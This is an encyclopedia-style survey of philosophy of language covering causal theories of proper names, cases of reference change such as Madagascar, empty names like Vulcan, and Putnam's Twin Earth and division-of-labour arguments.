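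Devitt's alternative is grounding. When someone focuses on an object in perception, the object is causally linked to her, and this link attaches the name to it without a description. This is plausible when the object is a person or an animal. It is harder to see how someone can focus on a star, and not just on the bright surface facing her, unless she has some idea of what kind of thing she is naming.

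Numbers have names, although they don't cause anything and so can't be perceived. A mathematician can introduce "π" for the ratio of a circle's circumference to its diameter, and everyone who learns the symbol from her can then talk about that number. The speakers are causally linked to one another, but the number plays no causal role in its baptism. Causal contact with the bearer therefore cannot be a general requirement for naming, and Devitt grants that names of numbers and the like need a different account. Neptune and Jack the Ripper are intermediate cases, because those who named them had seen their effects but, as far as they knew, not the bearers themselves. Kripke's own phrase, "chain of communication", fits these cases better than the label "causal theory".

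### Donnellan and Kaplan on what speakers hand on

In 1970 Donnellan thought that a name's referent must have some historical connection with the speaker's use of the name, but he could not say exactly what the connection was. Four years later, in *Speaking of Nothing*, he proposed that the referent is the individual who figures in the correct historical explanation of whom the speaker meant to say something about. Suppose a speaker says "Socrates was snub-nosed". Someone who knew all of history might find that the speaker says this because he has read translations of dialogues whose author modelled a character on a man he knew. The speaker then refers to that man.

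Bianchi and Bonanini (2014) argue in *Is there room for reference borrowing in Donnellan's historical explanation theory?* that Donnellan's account, which sounds like Kripke's, concerns a different history. Kripke traces the history of the name, whereas Donnellan traces how the speaker came to have someone in mind. Donnellan wrote that, as far as his theory goes, nobody need ever have called Socrates "Socrates". If Bianchi and Bonanini are right, speakers on Donnellan's view never borrow reference but fix it anew with every use. Devitt disagrees and considers the two proposals similar.

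Their best evidence is Donnellan's story of a student who talks for an hour at a party to a man he wrongly takes to be the famous philosopher J. L. Aston-Martin. The student later tells his friends that he met Aston-Martin, which Donnellan takes to be a false claim about the philosopher. But when the student adds that another guest, Robinson, tripped over Aston-Martin's feet, Donnellan is inclined to think that the student is referring to the man at the party. The student acquired the name before the party and never decided to use it differently, so the recursive rule implies that he refers to the philosopher both times. Kripke could treat this case like that of the two people who mistake Smith for Jones. The student has the man at the party in mind, but the name he uses is still the philosopher's. That seems the better account of the name, because the student would stop using it for the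 man at the party if he learned of his mistake.

Donnellan's idea fits thoughts better than names. Kamp recalls his mother's stories about her childhood apartment in Charlottenburg. Those stories let him think about the apartment, though he never had a name for it or knew its address. But if having something in mind were enough to refer to it by a name, a speaker could in principle use any name for anyone. Critics compared Donnellan's earlier view of descriptions to that of Humpty Dumpty, whose words mean whatever he chooses. Bianchi and Bonanini accept that speakers could in principle use any name, but think Donnellan's account must also include a speaker's expectations about her audience.

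David Kaplan, by contrast, proposed that speakers hand on the word itself. In his 1990 article *Words*, he compared a word to a living thing with a history, whereas logicians usually think of it as an abstract pattern and of each utterance as an instance of it. Someone creates the word, and it passes from person to person in speech and writing, often changing a good deal on the way. Kaplan imagined a Babylonian who admires a bright body in the evening sky and makes up a name for it. Our "Hesperus" would be that same word, though it no longer sounds the same.

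In Kaplan's view, an utterance is a case of the same word because the speaker intends to repeat that word, whether or not the two sound alike. He described an experiment in which a person hears a name, waits for a count of five and repeats it. Someone with a squeaky voice or a hearing defect may say the name in a way that sounds quite unlike what he heard, but he has still repeated it. A prankster who ignores what he hears and says names at random has not repeated anything, even if the sounds happen to match.

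On this view, the aardvark's owner has created a new word that merely sounds like the emperor's name. Kaplan called what the two words share a "generic name", and *Types, Tokens and Names* (2009) illustrates the term with two philosophers who share the generic name Greg. Kripke was sympathetic to counting names this way, so that people with different bearers in mind for "Aristotle" are using different names. Kamp, by contrast, prefers to say that "Julia" is a single, ambiguous name.

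Kaplan's proposal also requires less of the learner, who only has to intend to repeat a word that already has a bearer, not to keep its reference. But Kaplan admitted that he did not understand what happens inside a speaker between hearing a word and repeating it, so he relied on an unexplained intention just as Kripke had. John Hawthorne and Ernie Lepore doubted that the intention is enough. According to *A Debate about Words*, they thought that a speaker who fails badly enough by her community's standards may not have uttered the word she intended. In that case, whom she refers to depends partly on how other people speak now, as well as on where she got the name and what she meant to do with it.

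## Names that change bearer or have none

Under the recursive rule for names, a name changes its bearer only if somebody decides to use it for something new. In 1973 Gareth Evans objected that names also change their bearers by accident. His main example was "Madagascar", which he found in Isaac Taylor's 1898 book *Names and Their History*. According to Taylor, the name of a part of the African mainland passed to the great island off its coast because Marco Polo misunderstood a report by Malay or Arab sailors.

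### Madagascar and the switched babies

Philosophers usually say that Polo applied the name "Madagascar" to the island. Burgess, in *Madagascar revisited*, went back to Taylor's book in 2014 and concluded that sixteenth-century mapmakers more plausibly made the change. The name first referred to the mainland region around Mogadishu, in present-day Somalia. Polo never saw the region and took it for an island, perhaps because the Arabic word *jazira* can mean either "island" or "peninsula". But he was talking about Mogadishu, since most of what he wrote about the place fits Mogadishu and not Madagascar. He put it between Socotra and Zanzibar, and said that its people were Muslims who ate camels and that it had many elephants. According to *Notes on Marco Polo*, the spelling is also a mistake, because he probably wrote "Mogedascio" and copyists garbled it.

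European mapmakers then drew the island that Polo had described. Martin Behaim's globe of 1492 shows it north of Zanzibar, where there is no such island. A Portuguese ship first sighted the real one, probably on 10 August 1500 according to *La découverte de Madagascar par les Portugais au XVIe siècle*. The Portuguese named it after Saint Lawrence, whose feast falls on that day. Later mapmakers knew of no other island that Polo could have meant, so they labelled this one "San Lorenzo or Madagascar" and eventually just "Madagascar". Burgess compares this to reading that Baja California was an island and moving the name "California" to Vancouver Island.

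The recursive rule gives the wrong result for this history:

1. People on the Somali coast named the country around Mogadishu, so their uses of the name referred to that country.
2. Polo took over the name, through his informants, and intended to keep its reference. So his uses referred to the country around Mogadishu.
3. The mapmakers took over the name from Polo's book and intended to keep its reference, so theirs did too.
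4. We took over the name from the mapmakers and their readers, so ours do too.

Under the rule, a tourist who says "Madagascar is an island" has said something false about part of Somalia. This is absurd, but the rule implies it because nobody in the chain decided to give the name a new bearer, and the mapmakers were trying to find the old one.

In Evans's other example, which is imaginary, two mothers name their newborn sons, and someone then mixes up the babies. One mother named baby A "Jack", but she takes home baby B and calls him "Jack", as does everyone else. By the rule, the name still belongs to A, so when B's friends say forty years later, "Jack is a good plumber", they are talking about A, whom they have never met.

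Evans thought the rule went wrong by using one mechanism to give a word its meaning and another to preserve it. In his view, the same mechanism must do both. He imagined a man who joins a pub conversation about someone called Louis, who is in fact Louis XIII of France. When the man asks what Louis did next, he is asking about the king. Years later he has forgotten the conversation and has a confused idea that Louis was a basketball player. Evans denied that the man is still talking about the king in any interesting sense. This example is less convincing than "Madagascar", because one can reply that the man is talking about the king without knowing it, as people often do with half-remembered names.

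It is hard to find a rule that lets "Madagascar" come to refer to the island without also letting "Gödel" come to refer to Schmidt, the unknown man who proved the theorem in Kripke's story. In both cases, speakers get a name through a chain and believe things about its bearer that are really true of something else. Noonan, in *The Problem of Reference Change*, argues that Kripke cannot explain why the name changes its reference in one case but not the other.

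### The source of the information

Evans agreed with descriptivists that the information speakers associate with a name helps to select its bearer, but he denied that the bearer is whatever fits this information best. He compared reference to seeing. We see the tree that causes our visual experience, even if a tree in another country matches the experience better. Similarly, a name's bearer has to be the dominant source of the information, meaning the source of most of it or of its most important part. According to *Evans*, a University of Washington course handout, Kripke's causal chain runs from a baptism to later uses of the name, whereas Evans's runs from the object to what speakers believe.

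On this view, a name can change its bearer when its users come to get their information from something else. Suppose a youth nicknamed Turnip leaves his village. Fifty years later a stranger settles nearby as a hermit, and the old villagers wrongly conclude that Turnip has come back. As long as they live, "Turnip" remains the youth's name, and they would withdraw their claims about the hermit if they learned the truth. If the younger villagers have heard nothing about the youth, then once the old people die, the hermit is the dominant source of what the village believes about Turnip, and the name becomes the hermit's. But if the old people passed on many stories about the youth, the name may still be his.

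The theory gives the right results for Evans's examples. Almost everything we believe about Madagascar comes from the island, by way of people who have been there, and very little comes from Polo's reports of camels and elephants. Almost everything Jack's family believe about him comes from baby B. The name "Gödel" is a harder case. A student who has heard only that Gödel proved the theorem believes this because Gödel published the proof as his own, which seems to make Gödel the source. But Schmidt's work also helped cause the belief, since without it there would have been no proof to publish. Evans therefore needs a reason to count Gödel's fraud, rather than Schmidt's proof, as the source.

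Noonan's main objection is that Evans's theory may be no more than causal descriptivism, on which the descriptions themselves mention causes. Evans explained which source of information is "dominant" by how speakers would react if they learned the facts. If an impostor had replaced Napoleon while he was still an unknown officer and then risen to fame, we would say that Napoleon had once impersonated an officer. If the replacement had happened just before Waterloo, we would say that Napoleon did not fight there. But a descriptivist can use the same reactions to decide which descriptions have the most weight. The dominant source will then always be the thing that fits the dominant descriptions, because speakers cannot react in both ways at once. Evans could answer that the reactions are only evidence of where the information came from, but then he needs another way to measure dominance.

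In *The Varieties of Reference*, published in 1982 after his death, Evans gave a different account, which divides a name's users into producers and consumers. Producers use the name in their dealings with its bearer. Consumers only take over the name, and they depend on producers for new information. This explains the switched babies well. The people who feed baby B, dress him and call him "Jack" are producers, and nobody deals with baby A under that name. The account also fits Madagascar, where people who visited the island and called it by Polo's name became producers. The mapmakers never went there, so on this account the visitors may have completed the change instead.

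Evans held that we can think about an object only if we can distinguish it from everything else, a requirement he called Russell's Principle. Consumers of a name often cannot do this for its bearer, so he concluded that they can refer to a person by name without being able to think about him. Sainsbury (2025), in *"Adequate Ideas" and Proper Names*, argues that this is untenable. When a lecturer tells beginners that David Hume was an eighteenth-century philosopher, they can immediately refer to Hume, but on Evans's view some of them may be unable to think about him. Sainsbury asks how we would tell their essays from those of the students who can.

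Evans pointed out that a person can say something she does not understand, for instance by repeating a foreign sentence that a friend has told her when to use. Sainsbury accepts this but denies that learning a name is similar. A student who uses "Hume" intends to refer to Hume, and he cannot intend this without thinking about Hume. This seems right, and it means that Evans must give up either Russell's Principle or his easy account of how consumers refer. Sainsbury gives up the principle. On Sainsbury's view, what the student thinks about, as well as what he says, depends on where he got the name.

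### Many encounters instead of one

Devitt repairs the causal theory by allowing a name's chain to have more than one starting point. A baptism is only the first grounding of a name. Whenever someone uses the name because she perceives its bearer, she grounds it again, so most names are grounded in their bearers thousands of times. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a causal theory has to explain how a name's reference can change even though the historical fact of its baptism cannot. Devitt (2025) answers in *The Semantic Reference of Proper Names* that reference changes when the pattern of groundings changes.

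The switched babies are the best case for this view. Jack's mother grounds the name in baby A once or a few times, but family and friends then ground it in baby B every day for years, and these later groundings soon outweigh the first. "Madagascar" shifts similarly once Europeans who have seen the island start calling it that. "Gödel" does not shift to Schmidt, because nobody uses the name when they meet Schmidt.

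Devitt, like Kripke, explains why a single mistake does not change a name's bearer by distinguishing what a speaker has in mind from what her word refers to. Usually the name and the thought behind it come from encounters with the same person. The name changes its bearer only when speakers repeatedly use it with the same other person in mind. Devitt also imagines a cynical journalist who watches General Westmoreland, the American commander in Vietnam, at his desk and says, "Napoleon is inventing his body count". The journalist is talking about Westmoreland, but the joke works only if "Napoleon" still refers to the emperor.

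Michaelson (2022), in *The Vagaries of Reference*, objects that Devitt has to weigh a name's groundings against each other to decide when it has changed bearer, much as the cluster theory weighs descriptions. If recent groundings count for a great deal, names become unstable, but if they count for little, the sailors who land on the island go on saying false things about the African mainland for months, even though they understand each other perfectly when they talk about the island's harbours and trees. Devitt allows for a period in which it is indeterminate what the name refers to. That isn't a serious fault, because other changes in a language don't have exact dates either, but it is odd that the sailors have to wait before they can use the name to say anything true about the place they are standing on.

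### Baptisms that nobody intended

Kripke learned of the Madagascar case from Evans and mentioned it in the addenda to his lectures, writing only that the social character of naming was important and that the matter needed more discussion. He said more in reply to Michael Dummett in a conference discussion published in 1974. Dummett argued that if reference can shift despite an intention to preserve it, Kripke has to require that the intention succeed. The theory would then claim only that a name keeps its reference as long as everyone succeeds in keeping it, which is true but explains nothing.

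Kripke answered that a speaker can have conflicting intentions. A sailor intends to use "Madagascar" as he heard it and also to talk about the island in front of him, believing that the name already refers to that island. Normally the intention to follow earlier speakers prevails, because we use names to talk to each other and could not do so if everyone's private beliefs changed what names referred to. But if a whole community gets into the habit of using the name for the island, this habit overrides the older intention, and it is then a mistake to trace the chain back any further. The same explanation works for Jack. Kripke admitted that it was vague, and it gives no way to tell when a habit is strong enough.

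Burgess adds a condition that explains why such shifts are rare. A name can shift to another thing only if the new speaker knows that thing well enough to believe it is what people are talking about. The mapmakers met this condition because they knew of the island through the Portuguese. A student who has only heard of the theorem does not know of Schmidt in this way, so he cannot mistake Schmidt for the person called "Gödel". But suppose that Schmidt once showed a young woman his proof without telling her his name. When she later hears that Gödel is the author, she may well start using "Gödel" as a name for Schmidt. Other people's remarks about Gödel would probably make her notice the mistake, and she would then stop, because she wanted to use the name as they do. Nobody could correct the mapmakers, since Polo was the only link between them and the people who had used the name before.

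Noonan replies that acquaintance cannot be necessary. Kripke allows people to introduce a name by description, so a name should also be able to change its bearer by description, for instance if the mapmakers had known the island only as the largest one off East Africa. Noonan also argues that the student keeps referring to Gödel only because he belongs to a community of speakers, and that this gives him further descriptions, such as "the man under whose name the theorem was published". Noonan is probably right about acquaintance. His other point is weaker, because a student may have such a description even if it isn't what makes his word refer to Gödel.

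Michaelson defends the causal theory by allowing people to baptize things unintentionally. An unintentional baptism differs from a slip of the tongue in what happens afterwards. Louis Armstrong's improvised vocals on "Heebie Jeebies" were the first instance of scat singing, but only because other singers took up the style. Michaelson simplifies the history of Madagascar by supposing that the Portuguese captain Diogo Dias called the island "Madagascar" when he first saw it. If this remark was the first important step towards a lasting practice of using the name for the island, Dias baptized it, although he thought he was using an existing name for the place it already named. Likewise, the first person to call baby B "Jack" baptized him if the name stuck. If a nurse had discovered the mix-up within the hour, the remark would have been an ordinary mistake.

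This gives the right bearers without counting votes, and it lets Dias say true things about the island at once. Michaelson's preferred version adds that Dias was taking part in both the old practice and the new one, so there may be no simple answer to what his first remark referred to. The drawback is that what a speaker refers to can depend on the future. Two captains could be exact duplicates with exactly similar pasts, yet only one would have named an island, because his crew survived to pass on the name. Many people will find this hard to believe. It is easier to accept that later events help determine when a practice began than that they help determine what a man was talking about as he spoke.

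Sainsbury doubts that any name in these stories has changed its bearer. Like Kripke, he counts names by their bearers, so the mainland's "Madagascar" and the island's are two names that share a spelling. Polo or his readers tried to join an existing practice, failed, and started a new one without noticing. Santambrogio, in *Did Madagascar undergo a change in referent?*, also thinks a new name came into being. He points out that the aardvark's owner can truly say "Napoleon is not Napoleon", and one name can hardly change its bearer halfway through a sentence. This way of counting names is sensible, but it doesn't remove Evans's problem. We still need to know how people can start a new practice while trying to continue an old one, and Sainsbury admits that it is tricky to say what their failure consists in.

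### A cat, its surface and a moment of its life

All these repairs rely on encounters with the thing named, so they again face the difficulty of explaining how someone can name a star and not just its near side. A girl looks at a kitten and calls it "Minka". The kitten is a cause of what she sees, but so are the side of it that faces her, its fur, and the brief stage of its life that she is witnessing. She names what she sees as a cat, and it is hard to explain this by causes alone. Devitt and Kim Sterelny called this difficulty the "qua" problem, after the Latin word for "as", in their 1987 textbook *Language and Reality*.

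Repeated grounding helps a little. If the girl sees the cat again tomorrow and still calls it "Minka", the name can hardly refer to just a momentary stage of the cat. But every time she meets the cat she also meets its surface, so more encounters of the same kind can't settle which of the two the name refers to. Yang (2017), in *On Causal Theories of Proper Names*, also raises this problem for Evans, because the information that the girl associates with "Minka" comes from both the cat and its surface.

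Devitt and Sterelny proposed that the person who grounds a name must think of its bearer, at some level, under a general category such as "animal". A hiker sees a dark shape at dusk, takes it for a bear and calls it "Bruno". If the shape is a tree stump, then on this proposal he has named nothing, because there was no animal there. Yet it seems natural for him to say the next day that Bruno turned out to be a stump. Widening the category to "physical object" would allow this, but a wider category rules out less.

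This concedes to descriptivists that causal links alone do not fix what a name refers to, and that something in the baptizer's mind has to help. But the concession is limited, because "animal" is true of countless creatures and only the encounter makes "Minka" the name of this one. People who borrow the name need not know that Minka is an animal, so the arguments from ignorance and error are unaffected. The more serious worry is how the girl's concept of an animal got its extension. If encounters with animals fixed it, the same problem arises again, because every animal she has met was also a living thing, and perhaps every one was a mammal.

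Perception, rather than a description, may single out the cat. Evans rejected the view that we must classify an object correctly to think about it. In an example Sainsbury borrows from Michael Tye, an observer looking at a tree sees only bark until a camouflaged moth moves and stands out as a single thing. She can attend to the moth before she has any idea what it is. If vision divides a scene into whole objects like this, the girl does not need the thought "animal" to name the cat rather than its surface. Devitt now holds that groundings fully fix the reference of ordinary names, while the reference of a phrase such as "that cat" also depends on the description it contains. His view of names requires perception to select the bearer. Something inside the baptizer would therefore still help to determine what the name refers to.

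### Names that name nothing

In 1859 Le Verrier proposed that an unseen planet near the Sun was disturbing the orbit of Mercury, as Neptune disturbed the orbit of Uranus. Astronomers called it Vulcan and searched for it for decades. There was no such planet, and in 1915 Einstein explained Mercury's orbit without one. On the recursive rule, "Vulcan" refers to nothing, because no baptism attached it to anything. This result is correct, but supporters of the rule who agree with Mill about the meaning of names must still explain how "Vulcan does not exist" can be meaningful and true.

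In *Speaking of Nothing*, Donnellan proposed that a sentence of the form "N does not exist" is true if and only if the history of the uses of N ends in a block, which is an event that rules out any bearer, such as a mistaken hypothesis or a made-up story. He offered this as an account of when the sentence is true, not of what it means. A child who learns that Santa Claus does not exist learns nothing about the history of a name, though it seems to her that she has learned something about Santa Claus. But the proposal does let a causal theorist distinguish "Vulcan" from "Santa Claus" without descriptions, because the two histories end in different blocks.

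Santa Claus is a difficult case for this proposal, because the history of his name leads back to a real person. Saint Nicholas was a bishop who is said to have attended the Council of Nicaea in 325, and the familiar visitor with the reindeer appears in a poem of 1823. If every speaker in between meant to keep the name's reference, the recursive rule implies that Santa Claus existed and was a bishop. Kripke gave this as an example of a chain that fails to preserve reference. Donnellan can say that a block occurs where people stopped passing on beliefs about the bishop and began to tell a story. But that shift may have been as gradual and unintentional as the change in "Madagascar", and the same repairs would then have to explain it.

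Kripke treated fiction more fully in lectures he gave in 1973 and published forty years later as *Reference and Existence*. A novelist who writes about Sherlock Holmes only pretends to refer to a detective. A real detective who happened to have done everything in the stories would not be Holmes if Conan Doyle had never heard of him, just as Schmidt is not Gödel. However, Kripke thought that the stories create a fictional character, which is an abstract thing like a nation or a literary genre. A critic who says that Holmes is the most famous detective in fiction refers to this character. This account works well for Holmes but is less natural for Vulcan, because Le Verrier was not pretending, and astronomers who denied that Vulcan existed were denying the existence of a planet.

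Sainsbury accepts that a baptism can start a perfectly good practice although it names nothing. A couple who hope to have a child decide to call her Jane if she is a girl. They talk about painting Jane's room, but no pregnancy follows. When they give up hope, they change their minds about whether there will be a Jane, but the name means what it did before. Other people could have learned it from them in the usual way. Sainsbury describes what such a name contributes by the condition that something would have to meet to be its bearer:

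∀x ("Vulcan" refers to x ↔ x = Vulcan)

Standard logic assumes that every name has a bearer, so this formula would imply that "Vulcan" refers to something. Sainsbury uses free logic, which drops the assumption. On his account, "Vulcan does not exist" is true. A simple sentence such as "Vulcan is hot" is false, because it could be true only if the name had a bearer.

Empty names also challenge the claim that understanding a name means being related to its bearer. In 1860, an astronomer could understand "Vulcan" as well as "Neptune", but could not have told by reflection that only one of them named a planet. An internalist will say that he understood the same thing whether or not the planet existed. The same question arises about Dry Earth, an imaginary planet whose inhabitants only seem to see water. Sainsbury's account gives the externalist an answer for names. The astronomer and his colleagues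 shared a practice that began with Le Verrier's hypothesis, and a duplicate of him who had learned "Vulcan" from different people could have belonged to another practice, even if neither name had a bearer.

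## Putnam's Twin Earth argument

Someone can use a name correctly while knowing almost nothing about its bearer. People who use words for kinds of things, such as "water", "gold" and "tiger", can usually say what the stuff or the animal is like, but Putnam (1975) argued in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* that this knowledge does not settle what the words are true of. Conant (2022) says in *An Introduction to Hilary Putnam* that Putnam wrote the essay in December 1972, and that his opposition to treating the mind as self-contained owed something to his reading of Marx.

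Putnam thought that theories of meaning had long rested on two assumptions that nobody questioned:

- (I) To know the meaning of a word is to be in a certain psychological state.
- (II) The meaning of a word determines its extension, so words with the same meaning are true of the same things.

By "psychological state" Putnam meant here an internal state, one that a person could be in whether or not anything else existed. This excludes a man's jealousy of his neighbour, which requires the neighbour to exist. Putnam counted grasping one of Frege's senses as an internal state. If both assumptions are true, a word must have the same extension for two people in the same internal state. Putnam argued that it need not, and concluded that nothing we could call meaning satisfies both assumptions.

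### Water in 1750

Twin Earth is a distant planet almost exactly like ours, down to the English that some of its people speak. But the liquid in its rivers and taps, which they call "water", has a long and complicated formula that Putnam shortened to XYZ, rather than H₂O. It tastes like water and quenches thirst, and only a chemist could tell the two apart. Visitors from Earth would at first assume that Twin Earth had water. After analysing the liquid, they would report that on Twin Earth the word "water" means XYZ.

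In 1750 nobody on either planet could have made that analysis. Suppose that Oscar lived on Earth at that time and that his counterpart, Twin Oscar, lived on Twin Earth. The argument is:

1. Oscar and Twin Oscar were in the same internal state. They had the same feelings, and the same words ran through their heads.
2. Oscar's word "water" was true of H₂O and not of XYZ, while Twin Oscar's was true of XYZ and not of H₂O.
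3. So a speaker's internal state does not determine the extension of his words.
4. Words that differ in extension differ in meaning.
5. So a speaker's internal state does not determine what his words mean.

One objection to the first premise affects only the choice of water as the example. Human bodies contain a lot of water, so if Twin Earth has none, Twin Oscar cannot be an exact physical copy of Oscar. Putnam said that his stories did not require exact copies, but a strict test of internalism does. The usual answer, as Farkas (2006) explains in *Semantic Internalism and Externalism*, is to use a substance that the human body does not contain. Dierig (2025), in *Twin-Earth Externalism Revisited*, recommends a version by Burge in which Twin Earth has no aluminium but has another metal that looks like it and serves many of the same purposes.

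The fourth premise restates assumption II. The argument needs it because, as Farkas points out, it is hardly surprising that two people in different places refer to different things. When Oscar and Twin Oscar each say "I have a headache", they refer to different men, yet "I" means the same for both. Putnam himself said that words like "water" have "an unnoticed indexical component", because they apply to whatever is the same stuff as the water around here. So perhaps "water" also has one meaning on both planets and picks out a different liquid on each.

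Putnam rejected this because "water" does not behave like "I" or "here". If Oscar travelled to Twin Earth, his "here" would refer to Twin Earth as soon as he arrived, but his "water" would not at once become true of XYZ. If he pointed at a glass of XYZ and said "That's water", he would be wrong, but Twin Oscar would be right if he said the same words about the same glass. The simplest explanation is that they would be saying different things.

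Farkas replies that where a speaker acquired a word might matter, rather than where he uses it. "Water" could then have the same meaning for both men, but it would determine an extension only together with the surroundings in which each man learned the word. Wikforss objects, correctly, that this gives up the comparison with indexicals, but an internalist may not need the comparison. Everyone accepts that the meaning of "the inventor of bifocals" picks out Benjamin Franklin only with the help of historical facts, so meaning might depend on other outside facts too. The step from extension to meaning is therefore less secure than Putnam's slogan suggests, and some internalists have used this gap to argue for narrow content.

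The argument depends most on its second premise. If "water" in 1750 was true of both liquids, or if it was not yet settled whether it was, the two men's words did not differ in extension and the argument fails. Farkas notes that externalists could then use names instead, since Oscar and a duplicate whose planet had its own Aristotle would clearly use "Aristotle" to refer to different philosophers. But the example would no longer show anything about words for kinds.

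### Pointing at a sample

To explain how the word "water" could have excluded a liquid that none of its users could have told from water, Putnam starts with how people teach such words. A woman points at a glass and says "This liquid is water". She means that anything is water if it is the same liquid as this. Two samples are the same liquid if both are liquids and they share their important physical properties, normally what they are made of and how the parts fit together. She need not know what these properties are, and finding out may take centuries.

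The glass of water fixes what "water" refers to, much as the baby at a baptism fixes what a name refers to. In both cases, speakers can be ignorant or mistaken about what the thing is like. Unlike the name, which refers only to that baby, "water" applies to everything that is the same liquid as the sample.

If this glass turns out to contain gin, the woman will withdraw her explanation, because she assumed that it held the same liquid as most of what her community calls "water". No single glass matters much, and in this respect her explanation is more like one of Devitt's repeated groundings than a baptism. She must also have the category of liquids in mind, since the contents of the glass are also a drink and a cold object. Naming a cat rather than its surface raises the same problem. Putnam's "liquid" helps with this difficulty, but he counted "liquid" as a kind word too and did not analyse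 it.

Her explanation can be understood in two ways, which differ in what they imply about other possible situations. With w standing for any possible situation, they are:

∀w ∀x (x is water in w ↔ x in w is the same liquid as the sample in w)

∀w ∀x (x is water in w ↔ x in w is the same liquid as the sample in our world)

Putnam held that if the glass had contained XYZ, people would have been drinking something other than water. He rejected the other reading, on which XYZ would then have been water. His choice makes "water" a rigid designator, like Kripke's names. So if water is H₂O, it could not have been anything else, even though chemists had to discover that it is H₂O.

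Putnam later changed his mind about this consequence. Wikforss reports that in a 1990 paper Putnam considered a world with different laws of nature, where H₂O behaves nothing like our water, and doubted that we would call it water. He decided that it makes no sense to ask what is necessary and sufficient for being water in all possible worlds. The 1750 argument does not require an answer to that question, because Twin Earth is in our universe and has the same laws.

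The best support for the second premise is a story about Archimedes. In it, a piece of metal passes every test for gold available in his day but is not gold. Archimedes would have called it by the Greek word for gold, but Putnam thinks he would have been mistaken by his own standards. If we had melted the metal in front of him and it had separated into two different metals, he would have begun to doubt that it was gold. If we had then explained how its structure differed from that of his other samples, he would have agreed that it was not. Nobody can check what Archimedes would have said. But Putnam can use the story to answer the complaint that he is forcing modern chemistry on people who knew none, because the story is based on what those people were trying to do with their word.

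The philosopher Joseph LaPorte, whose work Wikforss discusses, thinks instead that earlier usage often leaves such questions open and that later speakers have to decide them. The history of the word "jade" supports his view. The word turned out to apply to two minerals with quite different chemical compositions, jadeite and nephrite, and people continued to count both as jade. Putnam accepted this about jade and added that if H₂O and XYZ had both been plentiful on Earth, we would say that there are two kinds of water. Wikforss asks why it should matter that XYZ is on another planet.

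Putnam can answer that no one on Earth had ever used XYZ as a sample. This answer works if people in 1750 cared whether a liquid had the same underlying structure as their samples, but not if they cared only about how it looked and what they could do with it. Putnam allowed that importance depends on people's interests, and that we may sometimes call XYZ "water" if we are using it as water, but he thought structure usually matters most. Whether it does for ordinary speakers is partly an empirical question, and psychologists have since studied what people call water.

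### Elms and beeches

Putnam had other examples that do not depend on undiscovered chemistry. Suppose that only an expert can tell aluminium pans from molybdenum ones. On Twin Earth, molybdenum is as common as aluminium is here, and the pans are made of it. The two words are switched, so people there call molybdenum "aluminium". Oscar and Twin Oscar know nothing about metals and may be in the same internal state, yet the word "aluminium" applies to a different metal when each of them uses it. A metallurgist from either planet could quickly tell the metals apart, whereas in 1750 nobody could have distinguished the two liquids.

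Putnam's most persuasive example is about trees. He admitted that he could not tell an elm from a beech, and that his concepts of the two were exactly the same. Yet his word "elm" was true of elms and his word "beech" of beeches, so a difference in his concepts cannot explain the difference in extension. To rule out a hidden difference in his internal state, Putnam imagined a duplicate on a planet with the same trees, where people call beeches "elms" and elms "beeches". The duplicate's brain is exactly like Putnam's, but his word "elm" is true of beeches.

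If a speaker who cannot tell elms from beeches used "elm" as just a vague word for some leafy tree, beeches would be elms in his sense of the word, or at least borderline cases. But Dierig describes such a speaker calling a beech an elm and being corrected by someone he knows to be an expert. The speaker accepts the correction and takes his sentence to have been false, which would make no sense if his "elm" covered both trees.

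Many people wear gold rings and care whether the gold is real, but few can test it. The others use the word "gold" and defer to those who can, so the community as a whole has a way of recognising gold even though most of its members do not. Putnam called this the division of linguistic labour. He compared such words to a steamship, which takes a crew to operate, and said that philosophers had thought of words too much as tools like hammers, which one person can use alone. He did not think that every word works this way; "chair" does not, and "water" did not before the rise of chemistry. He proposed, as a hypothesis for linguists to test, that every language community has at least some words that depend on this division of labour.

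An internalist may credit Oscar with the description "the tree that experts call 'elm'", but what that description picks out still depends on other people. Twin Oscar has the same description, and it picks out beeches for him because his experts use the word differently. Living experts may not be essential, however. If every botanist died tonight, Oscar's "elm" would presumably still apply to elms tomorrow, because he learned the word from people who used it for elms. Putnam regarded Kripke's chain of communication as a special case of the same cooperation between speakers.

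The arguments from water and from elms are independent of each other. Wikforss points out that dependence on experts cannot explain the 1750 case, because the best-informed people on the two planets would have described their liquids the same way. Someone could accept the elm argument, and so deny that an individual's internal states determine what her words mean, but still hold that the internal states of all the speakers together do. Conversely, Farkas mentions that Gregory McCulloch accepted the argument from natural kinds but not the one from the division of labour.

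### What a speaker has to know

Putnam thought that a speaker could use a name while knowing nothing about its bearer. He thought that using a word for a kind, such as "elm" or "tiger", requires some knowledge of the kind, though these examples could suggest otherwise. If a man points at a snowball and asks whether it is a tiger, we will say that he does not know what "tiger" means, even if he heard the word from a zoologist.

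According to Putnam, anyone who acquires a word such as "tiger" has to learn its stereotype, which is a conventional idea of what a normal member of the kind is like. The stereotype of a tiger includes stripes. This does not mean that all tigers have stripes, since some are albinos, or even that any do, since a stereotype can be wrong. Putnam suggested testing what a stereotype includes by having a linguist's assistant, who speaks excellent English but pretends never to have heard the word "tiger", ask people what it means. If stripes are part of the stereotype, people should typically mention them.

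How much a speaker must know to use a word competently varies by word and by culture. English speakers have to be able to tell tigers from leopards, but not elms from beeches. Putnam imagined a people who expect everyone to know the difference between the two trees. Their word for elms would have the same extension as ours, but "elm" would be only an approximate translation of it.

He proposed to describe the meaning of a word by a list with at least four components. For "water", the list looks like this on the two planets:

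| Component | "Water" on Earth | "Water" on Twin Earth |
|---|---|---|
| Syntactic markers | mass noun, concrete | mass noun, concrete |
| Semantic markers | natural kind, liquid | natural kind, liquid |
| Stereotype | colourless, transparent, tasteless, thirst-quenching | colourless, transparent, tasteless, thirst-quenching |
| Extension | H₂O, give or take impurities | XYZ, give or take impurities |

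Syntactic markers give the word's grammatical category. Semantic markers place the word in a broad system of classification, and people find them much harder to give up than the rest of the stereotype. We can easily imagine a tiger without stripes, but we need an elaborate story to imagine that tigers are not animals, such as Putnam's story that they had always been robots controlled from Mars.

All the components except the extension describe an individual speaker's competence, or what she must have in her mind to use the word properly. The extension is what the word is true of. Giving it as "H₂O" does not imply that she, or anyone else in 1750, knew the formula. Mental representation is therefore part of meaning but not all of it. Oscar and Twin Oscar represent their liquids in the same way, but their words differ in meaning because the extensions differ. Burge later argued that their beliefs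 differ as well.

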